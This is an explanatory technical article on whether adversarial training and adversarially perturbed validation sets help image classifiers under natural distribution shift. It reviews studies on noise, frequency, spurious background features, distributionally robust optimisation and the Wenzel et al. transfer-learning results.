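*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) presents ARES-Bench, a large benchmark that tests adversarial and natural robustness together, which earlier benchmarks had rarely done.

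Recent evidence from bird sounds is more favourable to adversarial training than the ResNet-50 results on photographs. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) trains on recordings focused on individual birds and tests on passive recordings of whole soundscapes, a large natural shift. Adversarial training improved performance on the soundscapes. Image classifiers may not benefit in the same way, because the data and the shift are so different.

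A hidden test can also break the link between a spurious feature and the label. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) analyse such shifts mathematically for linear classifiers in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* and test their results on artificial Gaussian data. They find that adversarial perturbations can increase a classifier's reliance on the spurious feature, but ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce it when the training data is moderately biased.

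The table below sorts the results on images by type of shift. "Helps" and "hurts" refer to accuracy on the shifted images, compared with ordinary training of the same network:

| Shift | Adversarial training for robustness | Training on clean and adversarial images together |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs (ImageNetV2, ObjectNet) | Usually hurts, because standard accuracy falls | Usually helps by a few points at most; the pixel attack hurt MLP-Mixer |
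| Neighbouring video frames | Hurts ResNet-50 on average, despite positive effective robustness | No separate figure for the AdvProp models in the 204-model study |
| Photographs a ResNet-50 got wrong (ImageNet-A) | No clear effect on ResNet-50, which scores near chance either way | Helps large networks, mostly in line with their better standard accuracy |
| Renditions and sketches | Helps some models, by 5.7 points in one case | Helps, often by 5 points or more |
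| Corruptions (synthetic) | Hurts ResNet-50 on average | Usually helps |

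## Why does adversarial training help with some shifts and hurt on others?

Foggy pictures, sketches and new photographs lie far outside the perturbation budget used in adversarial training, so any change the training makes to accuracy on them is a side effect. These side effects are easiest to explain for random noise.

### Errors in random noise

Think of every possible image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. Around a photograph x, a classifier labels some points correctly and others wrongly. Adding random noise to x picks points around it at random, while an adversarial attack looks for the nearest wrong one. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, point out that for a linear classifier each of these determines the other, because the boundary between right and wrong is flat. If noise with standard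 deviation σ per pixel value causes errors at a rate μ, the nearest error lies at the distance

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54 away from the original. A classifier that gets 99% of those copies right therefore has an error more than twenty times closer than the copies themselves.

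Deep networks have curved decision boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula by experiment. For each test image, they measured the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the measurements for most images were close to what the formula predicts for a linear boundary. Adversarial training increased both the noise level and the distance, and increased the distance by more than the formula predicts.

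A theorem also shows that, for any classifier, if noisy copies of an image have an error rate of μ, at least half of them lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Training can push errors beyond this distance from typical noisy images only by lowering the error rate in noise. Exceptions are possible because the theorem covers noisy images, not clean ones. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training had made a network for handwritten digits more robust to small perturbations but no better in noise.

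Adversarial training helps with noise but can hurt on other corruptions. On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network scored 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one.

### Fine and coarse detail

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain this difference in terms of frequency. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry gradual changes, such as a sky that is brighter than the ground, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Networks can make good use of detail that people hardly see. An ImageNet network scored about 50% on images with only their high frequencies left.

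Yin and colleagues added waves of different frequencies to CIFAR-10 test images, one at a time and all with the same ℓ2 norm, and measured the error rates of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was far more robust than the ordinary one at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the lowest.

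Noise and blur mostly affect fine detail, while fog and low contrast mostly affect the broad pattern of light and dark. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five severities, largely follows that division:

| Test images | Ordinary training (%) | Training with Gaussian noise (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 |
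| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy by almost four points but made the mean corruption error 8% worse, because that score divides the errors on each corruption by the ordinary network's errors. For example, errors under brightness changes rose from 5% to 13%, which lowers average accuracy only slightly but more than doubles the ratio for brightness.

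Networks trained without adversarial training but with a filter in front of them give better evidence that frequency matters. On ImageNet, a filter that removed the lowest frequencies raised accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and lowered it on Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 39.8%. A filter that removed high frequencies lowered accuracy on fog to 40.3% and raised it on noise to 49.0%.

Frequency is only part of the explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that matched fog's average strength at each frequency. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because most of the content in natural images is at low frequencies.

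### The size of the budget

The network in the table had trained against perturbations of up to 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) also tried smaller budgets in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*. Their ResNet-18 averaged 74.6% accuracy on the corrupted images after ordinary training, 82.7% after adversarial training with a budget of 1/255, and 73.8% with 8/255. A larger budget lowers clean accuracy, and at 8/255 that loss cancelled the gain in robustness. Accuracy on the fog and contrast corruptions fell even with a well-chosen budget.

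On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adversarial training raised corruption accuracy only slightly, from 47.5% to 47.7% with ℓ∞ training and to 48.4% with ℓ2 training.

The budget may also explain a disagreement in the literature. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ℓ∞ adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially on fog and contrast. Kireev and colleagues point out that such comparisons used publicly available robust models without adjusting the budget for corruptions.

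If the benefit is mainly robustness to noise, a developer might train on noisy images instead. But Kireev and colleagues found that training only on noisy images does little to control errors at distances shorter than the noise typically produces. In a space with many dimensions, noise of a fixed strength almost always moves an image about the same distance. A network trained only on such images had its lowest loss near the training noise level and a higher loss on clean images. Adversarial training avoids this problem because it looks for the worst point anywhere within the perturbation budget. Adding noise to only half the training images also addresses it, and takes less computation than adversarial training. This raised accuracy on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 80.5% to 85.0%, compared with 83.4% for ℓ2 adversarial training. The comparison somewhat favours noise training, because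 several of the test corruptions are noise.

### Misleading detail in unmodified photographs

Fine detail can also mislead a network in unaltered images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, ran an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one (ℓ2 budget 1) on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 of them, and only the adversarially trained one on 2,140. Adversarial training therefore lowered overall accuracy by 5.7 points, but it helped on a sizeable group of images.

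Zhang and colleagues filtered out high frequencies to test whether fine detail was responsible. The ordinary network then classified 31.8% of the 2,140 images correctly. With a stronger filter, it classified only 23.7% of the other 5,002 correctly. Fine detail seems to have hurt the network's accuracy on some images and helped it on others.

The recovery on the 2,140 images is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ordinary network got all of them wrong and no alteration could lower its score. Cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 images out of the group and 873 others in, which suggests that many of these images lie close to the boundary between two labels. The effect of the misleading detail also depends on the rest of the picture. When Zhang and colleagues transplanted the detail onto an image that both networks classified correctly, the ordinary network gave the same wrong label in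 only 0.17% of cases.

### How adversarial training can add weight to a spurious feature

Adding fog or noise to an image leaves the object in its usual surroundings, but a new photograph may show it somewhere else. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on the surroundings. They start with linear regression, in which a model predicts a number Y as a sum of the features in X, each multiplied by a weight in θ. Core features determine Y, apart from random noise. Spurious features are correlated with the core features but add no information about Y once the core features are known. Without an attacker, the best model gives every spurious feature a weight of zero.

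Now let an attacker change the features by up to ε in the ℓp norm. For a prediction error r = Y − θ·X, the attacker can increase the absolute error by at most ε‖θ‖_q, where ‖·‖_q is the dual norm, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. The worst squared error is therefore (|r| + ε‖θ‖_q)². If the features and the noise are Gaussian, r has a normal distribution with mean zero and some standard deviation σ, and the average of |r| is c₁σ, with c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Multiplying out and taking the average gives

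$$L(\theta)=\sigma^2+2c_1\sigma\,\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2=c_2\sigma^2+\left(c_1\sigma+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2$$

with c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. Here σ² is the ordinary mean squared error, which itself depends on θ. Adversarial training therefore accepts a somewhat larger ordinary error in exchange for smaller weights. The attack determines how to measure their size. For ℓ2 attacks the dual is again the ℓ2 norm, for ℓ∞ attacks it is the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute weights), and for ℓ1 attacks it is the largest single weight.

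Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value x in training. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) then give identical predictions, but their ℓ2 norms are 1 and 0.71, so ℓ2 training favours splitting the weight. With σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, splitting it lowers the ℓ2 adversarial loss from 0.036 to 0.026 and leaves the ordinary loss at 0.010. The ℓ1 norm is 1 for both pairs, so ℓ∞ training does not favour using the spurious feature.

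This changes if the spurious feature is three times as large, with the value 3x. A weight of 1/3 on it alone now gives the same prediction as before, and the ℓ1 norm drops to 1/3. The table also shows what each model predicts if the spurious feature changes sign at test time. The correct prediction is still x:

| Size of spurious feature | Weights (core, spurious) | ℓ2 norm (ℓ2 attacks) | ℓ1 norm (ℓ∞ attacks) | Prediction after the sign flips |
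|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as core | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | x |
| Same as core | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Three times core | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | x |
| Three times core | (0, 1/3) | 0.33 | 0.33 | −x |
| Three times core | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.32 | 0.40 | −0.8x |

After the flip, the evenly split model gives every input a score of zero, so it can no longer separate the classes. The two models that rely mostly on the larger spurious feature get the sign wrong for every input. Before the flip, these three models were at least as robust to both attacks as the core-only model.

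The difference between the norms comes from how each limits the attacker. Under ℓ2, changing one feature more means changing the others less, so a model gains by spreading its weight across features. Under ℓ∞, the attacker can change every feature by ε at once, so spreading the weight gives no protection. Using a large feature does help, because it needs only a small weight, so a change of ε has little effect on the prediction.

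Real spurious features don't match core features exactly, so relying on them increases σ. Moayeri and colleagues simulated this with two core and three spurious features. For ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the share of weight on the spurious features rose with the attack budget, but for ℓ∞ attacks it rose only when they scaled up the spurious features. The theory still assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate inputs and that the training data are unlimited. The first assumption often holds for a background, which occupies its own part of the picture, but not for the colour of the object itself.

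### Tests on backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks. These were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, each trained with five ℓ2 budgets (0.25 to 5) and five ℓ∞ budgets (0.5/255 to 8/255). They compared them with ordinary networks on five benchmarks. Four of these measure reliance on backgrounds directly:

| Benchmark | Measurement | ℓ2-trained networks | ℓ∞-trained networks |
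|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Loss of accuracy when an object's new background comes from a random class instead of its own | Larger loss in 9 of 10 | Larger loss in 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Loss of accuracy when land birds appear over water and water birds over land | Larger loss in 10 of 10 | Larger loss in 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10 | Sensitivity to noise on the object, relative to noise on the background | Falls as the budget grows | Also falls |
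| Salient ImageNet-1M | The same for core and other regions, with 1,000 classes instead of 10 | Falls as the budget grows | No consistent fall |

The ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy on ImageNet-9 when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Both losses are relative to the network's initial accuracy, which was lower for the robust network. The theory predicts the contrast between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ if most background features are not especially large. Moayeri and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the two noise tests. With 1,000 classes, a smaller change is enough to make a background resemble that of another class, so the spurious features are in effect smaller.

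For the fifth benchmark, ObjectNet, Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy by its ImageNet accuracy. This ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks, while the same ratio for ImageNet-C was roughly constant. They conclude that adversarial training hurts specifically when a shift breaks spurious correlations.

The ObjectNet result is less convincing than the background tests, because a less accurate network can keep a smaller share of its ImageNet accuracy even without adversarial training. On ImageNetV2, AlexNet kept 78% of its ImageNet accuracy and ResNet-152 kept 86%. A comparison with ordinary networks of equal accuracy, as in effective robustness, would separate the effect of adversarial training from that of lower accuracy. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects, so a loss there may not come from backgrounds.

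In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues added a spurious feature to CIFAR-10 by tinting the images red for five classes and green for the other five, with some exceptions. They then trained networks on these images normally, without adversarial training. When the test images were tinted the same way, networks trained with fewer exceptions did better under attack. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain on clean images. A network can therefore have higher adversarial accuracy because it relies on a cue that will fail under shift.

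### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance

Some of the ℓ∞-trained networks relied on backgrounds less than ordinary networks. The theorem allows ℓ∞ training to ignore a spurious feature, but Moayeri and colleagues say it doesn't explain why reliance on one would fall. Wang and colleagues offer a possible reason in a 2026 analysis that considers both the strength of the spurious correlation and how separable each feature is, meaning how far apart the two classes lie on that feature relative to the spread within each class.

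Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes with every update, so Wang and colleagues replace it with two stages. They fit a linear classifier to clean data, perturb the data once against it, and fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. They then test both classifiers on balanced data, in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

With ℓ∞ perturbations, the second classifier did better than the first when the spurious correlation was moderate, over a wide range of separabilities. It also did better under a strong correlation if the core feature was more separable than the spurious one. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was more separable, both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations could lower accuracy.

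A rough calculation shows how adversarial training can favor either core or spurious features. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.01 moves every feature by 0.01 away from the label. Suppose the core feature averages 1 in the direction of the label. A spurious feature of the same size that agrees with the label 60% of the time averages only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The attack removes 1% of the core signal and 5% of the spurious signal, so the adversarially trained classifier does better to rely more on the core feature. If the spurious feature is twice as large and agrees with the label 95% of the time, it averages 1.8 and loses only about 0.6%, so the classifier does better to rely more on the spurious feature.

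This refines Moayeri and colleagues' result more than it contradicts it, since both analyses find that ℓ∞ perturbations are harmful when the spurious feature is the stronger one. Standard adversarial training produced the same pattern on Wang and colleagues' synthetic Gaussian data. The explanation remains untested on real photographs because nobody has a good way to measure how separable a background is in them.

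Another way to reduce reliance on backgrounds is to change the attack. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) computes one perturbation for all the images from a training domain instead of one for each image. Cats on grass differ in pose and fur, but the grass is much the same, so a shared perturbation should mainly disrupt the grass. After training on ImageNet-9 images with backgrounds from the right class, accuracy on images with random backgrounds was 72.6%, slightly more than the 71.9% from ordinary training.

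Xin and colleagues also distinguish a correlation shift, in which familiar backgrounds appear with different labels, from a diversity shift, in which the test images have a style absent from training. Moayeri and colleagues' theorem is about correlation shifts, so it gives no reason to expect adversarial training to hurt on sketches, where some robust networks did well.

### Changes in shape, layout and texture

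Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, tested changes that people would describe in words, such as a darker sky or a flatter mountain. They used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of ImageNet classes. Its early layers mostly control shape and layout, and its later layers texture and other fine features. For each generated picture, they chose a wrong label at random, then gradually enlarged a change to BigGAN's internal values until the classifier gave that label. A person who did not know the experiment's purpose checked the pictures, and they excluded those that no longer showed the original class.

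The table gives the average size of the change that fooled each classifier, so a higher number means more robustness. The sizes are comparable only within a column:

| Classifier | First six layers (shape, layout) | Middle six | Last six (texture, fine detail) | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 adversarial training | 33 | 21 | 141 | 36 |
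| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ adversarial training | 29 | 22 | 102 | 35 |
| EfficientNet-B4 NoisyStudent | 97 | 22 | 24 | 36 |

Adversarial training made ResNet-50 much more robust to fine changes and much less robust to changes in shape and layout. Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks depend mainly on texture, while adversarially trained ones learn to ignore it and depend on larger features. Some of these can be fragile, such as background colour. This could also explain the gains on sketches, which have outlines but little of the original texture, though the experiment did not test sketches.

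Only the first column supports Dunn and colleagues' claim that adversarial training is counterproductive for these semantic changes. When the search could alter every layer, it needed changes more than eight times as large to fool the adversarially trained ResNet-50s as to fool the ordinary one. The search also looks for the smallest change to each picture that fools the classifier, so it measures a worst case, unlike a hidden test set of new photographs.

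## How would adversarial images in the validation set bring it closer to the hidden test?

A developer can also use adversarial images without training on them, by attacking each finished candidate model on the validation images and preferring those that keep more of their accuracy. An ordinary validation set contains only images from P, so it is usually easier than a shifted hidden test. Perturbing the images makes the validation set harder, and the developer hopes that models that classify them well will also do well on new photographs or drawings.

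### How to compute a mixed score

1. Choose an attack, a norm and a perturbation budget ε.
2. Copy the validation images and perturb the copies, keeping their labels.
3. Measure each candidate's accuracy on the original images and on the perturbed copies.
4. Choose a weight λ between 0 and 1 and combine the two accuracies into one score.
5. Rank the candidates by that score and submit the first.

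The mixed validation score of a model f is

$$S(f)=(1-\lambda)\,\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_P(f)+\lambda\,\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_{\mathrm{adv}}(f)$$

A developer who adds one perturbed copy of every image to the validation set and computes accuracy over the whole set is using λ = 0.5. Adding a perturbed copy of only every fourth image gives λ = 0.2.

The weight sets how much clean accuracy the developer will give up for robustness. Suppose one model is Δc points less accurate than another on clean images but Δa points more accurate under attack. It gets the higher score if

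$$\lambda>\frac{\Delta_c}{\Delta_c+\Delta_a}$$

For a model that is 2 points behind on clean images and 18 points ahead under attack, the threshold is 0.1.

The choice of λ can easily determine which method scores best. The table uses accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (2023). TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. B-MTARD, which the paper introduces, trains a network to imitate two others, one accurate on clean images and one adversarially robust.

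| Training | Clean accuracy (λ = 0) | S with λ = 0.1 | S with λ = 0.5 | Accuracy under PGD (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | **94.6** | **85.1** | 47.3 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 84.2 | 80.4 | 65.1 | 46.0 |
| TRADES | 83.0 | 79.9 | 67.7 | **52.4** |
| B-MTARD | 88.2 | 84.5 | **69.9** | 51.7 |

If every candidate scores zero under attack, S is (1 − λ) times clean accuracy, and the ranking is the same as without the attack. Ordinarily trained networks can all score zero at the usual ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, so a developer choosing between them needs a smaller budget.

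The type of attack can also change which network scores higher. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the ordinary ResNet-18 had 75.2% clean accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 56.2%. With λ = 0.5, the ordinary network scored higher under the one-step attack, 41.6 to 41.0. Under PGD, the ordinary network's adversarial accuracy fell from 8% to zero, and the adversarially trained network scored higher, 38.7 to 37.6.

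### Fresh attacks or one fixed set

The developer can attack each candidate separately or compute the perturbations once, against a source model, and show all the candidates the same images. Only separate attacks measure adversarial accuracy as defined earlier, but they take a lot of computation. With 50 candidates, 10,000 validation images and 20 PGD steps, they require ten million gradients. Spratling used AutoAttack, a strong combination of several attacks, and perturbed only 1,000 images for networks trained on ImageNet to limit the computation. With 1,000 images, an adversarial accuracy of 45% has a margin of error of about three points, so small differences between candidates may be due to chance.

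The adversarial images in a fixed validation set only have to be generated once. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) applied several attacks to 10,000 images from ImageNet's training set to make a validation set of 70,000 adversarial images. It used two test sets, one made by attacking a network that had also been used to make the training images and one made by attacking a held-out network.

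The held-out network was a sensible precaution, because perturbations computed against one model often do less harm to another, as they did to the digit network of Goodfellow and colleagues. A fixed set of adversarial images therefore puts the source model at a disadvantage if it is also a candidate. The developer can avoid this by using a source model that is not a candidate, though candidates that closely resemble it may still do worse than the rest.

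### Similar scores in research on attacks

Nobody seems to have published this mixture as a way to predict accuracy on a naturally shifted test set, but the formula is familiar from research on adversarial defences. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) call it weighted robust accuracy in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*. They used it to analyse when extra knowledge, such as the rule that stop signs are octagonal, makes a road sign classifier more reliable.

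In their version, the weights are the probabilities that an input is benign or adversarial. If someone has tampered with one road sign in ten, then λ = 0.1, and S is the expected accuracy on the road. A hidden test made of unmodified photographs contains no adversarial images, so the same reasoning would give λ = 0. A developer who chooses a higher value is assuming that adversarial accuracy helps predict accuracy under Q. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that every selection rule needs an assumption of this kind.

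Researchers also use clean and adversarial accuracy together to choose checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different points in training. The two accuracies often peak at different times, so the choice of checkpoint affects the results. For each method, the B-MTARD paper reports the checkpoint with the best weighted robust accuracy, which weights clean and adversarial accuracy equally. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) selects by adversarial validation accuracy alone, which corresponds to λ = 1.

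Other researchers set a limit on the loss of clean accuracy instead of choosing a weight:

- *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) concerns models that recognise where a photograph was taken. It keeps the most robust checkpoint whose clean accuracy on the validation set is within a stated number of points of the original model's. If no checkpoint qualifies, it keeps the original model.
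- *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) accepts a setting only if the model keeps at least 90% of the baseline's clean accuracy and does better than the baseline under attack.

A limit is easier to interpret than a weight. A developer can defend a decision to give up at most one point of clean accuracy, whereas the effect of setting λ = 0.3 depends on how widely the candidates' adversarial accuracies vary.

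Some evaluations also mix the images themselves. *A Hybrid Defense Strategy for Boosting Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) retrained CLIP mostly on adversarial images and validated it on a mix of clean and adversarial ones. Spratling's benchmark averages one accuracy measure over five types of data: clean, corrupted and adversarial images, objects from unknown classes, and unrecognisable patterns. Both were meant to evaluate models on the kinds of data they contain, and a good result on such a mix is not in itself evidence that a model will classify new photographs well.

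### Breaking a tie

The best case for the mixed score is a tie. Clean accuracy cannot separate models that score the same, and D'Amour and colleagues showed that such models can differ considerably under shift. Here is an invented example with a weak attack:

| Model | Clean validation (%) | Under attack (%) | S with λ = 0.2 | Hidden test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 30 | 66.8 | 60 |
| B | 76 | 45 | 69.8 | 66 |

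Any λ above zero selects B, which scores six points higher on the hidden test. A developer who saw only clean accuracy would have to guess between the two models, and would score 63% on average. Using the mixed score therefore gains three points on average here. It doesn't reduce clean accuracy, because the two models are tied on it.

The example works because it assigns the more robust model the higher hidden score. In a real pair with similar validation results, the AdvProp version of EfficientNet-B2 was much more robust to attack than the ordinary version but did slightly worse on ImageNetV2. A six-point gain is more plausible if the hidden test contains drawings or other renditions, since training on adversarial images has often helped with those.

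### A guarantee for nearby distributions

A more theoretical argument for the mixed score comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which means choosing a model by its loss on the worst distribution within some distance of P. The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far images must move to turn one distribution into another under the plan that moves them least. The strictest version, W∞, measures each plan by the largest distance that any single image moves.

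Adversarial accuracy turns out to be exactly such a worst case. A lemma in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) states, in terms of errors, that for any classifier

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{adv}}(f)=\inf_{R:\;W_\infty(R,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{acc}_R(f)$$

where R ranges over distributions of moved images that keep their labels. The reasoning is fairly simple. Moving every image to the worst point within its budget produces a distribution within ε of P, so the worst distribution does at least as much harm as the attack. Any other distribution within ε of P also comes from moving each image by at most ε, and no such move can do more harm than the worst one. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the same equality for a broad class of losses.

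If the hidden test's distribution Q lies within ε of P, a model's true adversarial accuracy is a lower limit on its expected accuracy under Q. In the invented example, the limits would be 30% for A and 45% for B, but an attack can miss harmful perturbations, so the true limits may be lower than these measured figures. Lower limits also don't show which model will do better on the hidden test. A could score 70% on some Q within ε of P while B scores 50%, because the changes that hurt B may leave A unaffected.

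Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, limit the average cost of moving an image instead of the largest distance. If the cost is the squared distance and the limit is 1, every image can move by 1, or one image in a hundred can move by 10 while the rest stay where they are. This covers more distributions than a strict limit of 1 on every image. To compute the worst case, they replace the limit ρ with a penalty γ on the cost c of each move:

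$$\sup_{R:\;W_c(R,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{R}\,[L(\theta,x,y)]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\left\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\sup_{x'}\big(L(\theta,x',y)-\gamma\,c(x',x)\big)\right]\right\}$$

The right side replaces the left side's search over distributions with a separate search around each image. For example, let a linear classifier's loss be the negative margin, −y(w·x + b), and let the cost be the squared Euclidean distance. For a given γ, the best perturbation of each image raises the loss minus the penalty by ‖w‖₂²/(4γ). Adding γρ and minimizing over γ gives γ = ‖w‖₂/(2√ρ) and a total increase of ‖w‖₂√ρ. An ℓ2 attack that can move every image by up to √ρ would raise the average loss by the same amount.

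For any fixed γ, the expression in braces is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so Sinha and colleagues can certify a model without finding the best γ. They still have to do the search around each image, which gradient ascent does reliably if the loss is smooth and γ is large enough. But a large γ corresponds to a small ρ, so their guarantees cover only what they call small to moderate robustness. For networks with ReLU units, which are not smooth, finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

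### Is the hidden test close enough?

Natural shifts usually change an image by far more than these guarantees cover. Brightening a photograph evenly by 5% of the pixel range changes every value by nearly 13/255, over three times the usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet.

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) derive a related bound in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*. If small perturbations of the training images barely change a model's loss, and there are enough training images, then the model's loss on any nearby distribution cannot be much higher than its training loss. They note that the bound is uninformative for distant distributions such as ImageNet-R, because most pixels differ between a photograph and a cartoon.

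The bound is also loose for nearby distributions. The number of training images it requires grows at least in proportion to the number of pixel values, and usually far faster. Yi and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, but both are synthetic shifts. The theory also cannot explain why some adversarially trained networks did well on the renditions in ImageNet-R, which lie outside its range.

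*Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) measures the distance between images by the output of the network's last hidden layer rather than by their pixels. Adding colour to a greyscale picture changes many pixel values but may hardly change these features, so a realistic shift can be a small distance. Volpi and colleagues repeatedly attacked the current network under this measure and added the resulting images to its training set. This improved performance on unfamiliar sets of digits, and on street scenes in other seasons and weather.

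Volpi and colleagues added the adversarial images to the training set, not the validation set, and their method would be hard to turn into a mixed score. It measures distance in each network's own features, so the same limit on distance allows different changes to the images for different candidates. The right distance is also unknown in advance, so they trained several models for different distances and, for each test image, used the model with the most confident answer.

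### How much does adversarial accuracy add?

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) tested the idea behind the mixed score most directly, in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks of nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet, using 36 datasets from ten tasks. The datasets included satellite images, tissue samples, camera-trap photos of animals, and drawings of everyday objects. They paired each training dataset with shifted versions of the same task, which gave 172 pairs.

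For each network, they measured ordinary accuracy and accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of two sizes, among other scores. They then tested how well each score, measured on images like the training data, predicted errors on the shifted images:

1. Within each pair of datasets, compute the rank correlation between the score and the shifted error over all the networks.
2. Average the correlations, giving every task the same weight.
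3. To see what a score adds, fit a straight line that predicts shifted error from ordinary error. Correlate the score with whatever the line leaves unexplained.

Ordinary accuracy was the best predictor available from a single dataset, with an average rank correlation of about 0.49. Adversarial accuracy was a weaker predictor, and Wenzel and colleagues found that it added "marginal to no information" after the adjustment in the last step. It had seemed predictive almost entirely because networks with higher ordinary accuracy also tended to do better under attack.

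An unadjusted correlation can be misleading. Accuracy on corrupted images had a correlation of 0.44 with shifted accuracy, almost as high as that of ordinary accuracy, but after the adjustment it was 0.01.

The adjustment slightly understates what a second score can add. Wenzel and colleagues removed the influence of ordinary accuracy from the shifted errors but not from the second score, and the part of that score that repeats ordinary accuracy weakens the correlation. For corrupted images, the second score's correlation with ordinary accuracy was 0.68, so a full correction would raise the adjusted correlation from 0.01 to only about 0.014. The correction would be larger for a score that followed ordinary accuracy more closely, but a correlation near zero would still be small.

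A factor analysis by Wenzel and colleagues supports the same conclusion. This method explains the variation in many measurements using a few underlying factors. One factor covered ordinary, corrupted and adversarial accuracy. Performance on the shifted datasets had a second factor, which was almost unrelated to adversarial accuracy on familiar images. Adversarial accuracy therefore seems to miss the same part of shifted performance that ordinary accuracy misses, which is the part a developer needs to predict when two models tie on ordinary accuracy.

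These results are averages, so adversarial accuracy could still help on particular shifts. It would be most useful as a tie-breaker in the pairs where networks with nearly identical ordinary accuracy had very different shifted accuracy, but the average does not show how it performed on those pairs alone. The networks had also been fine-tuned without adversarial training, so their robustness probably varied less than it would in a mix of ordinary and adversarially trained candidates. Taori and colleagues did include adversarially trained models and also found almost no added information for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

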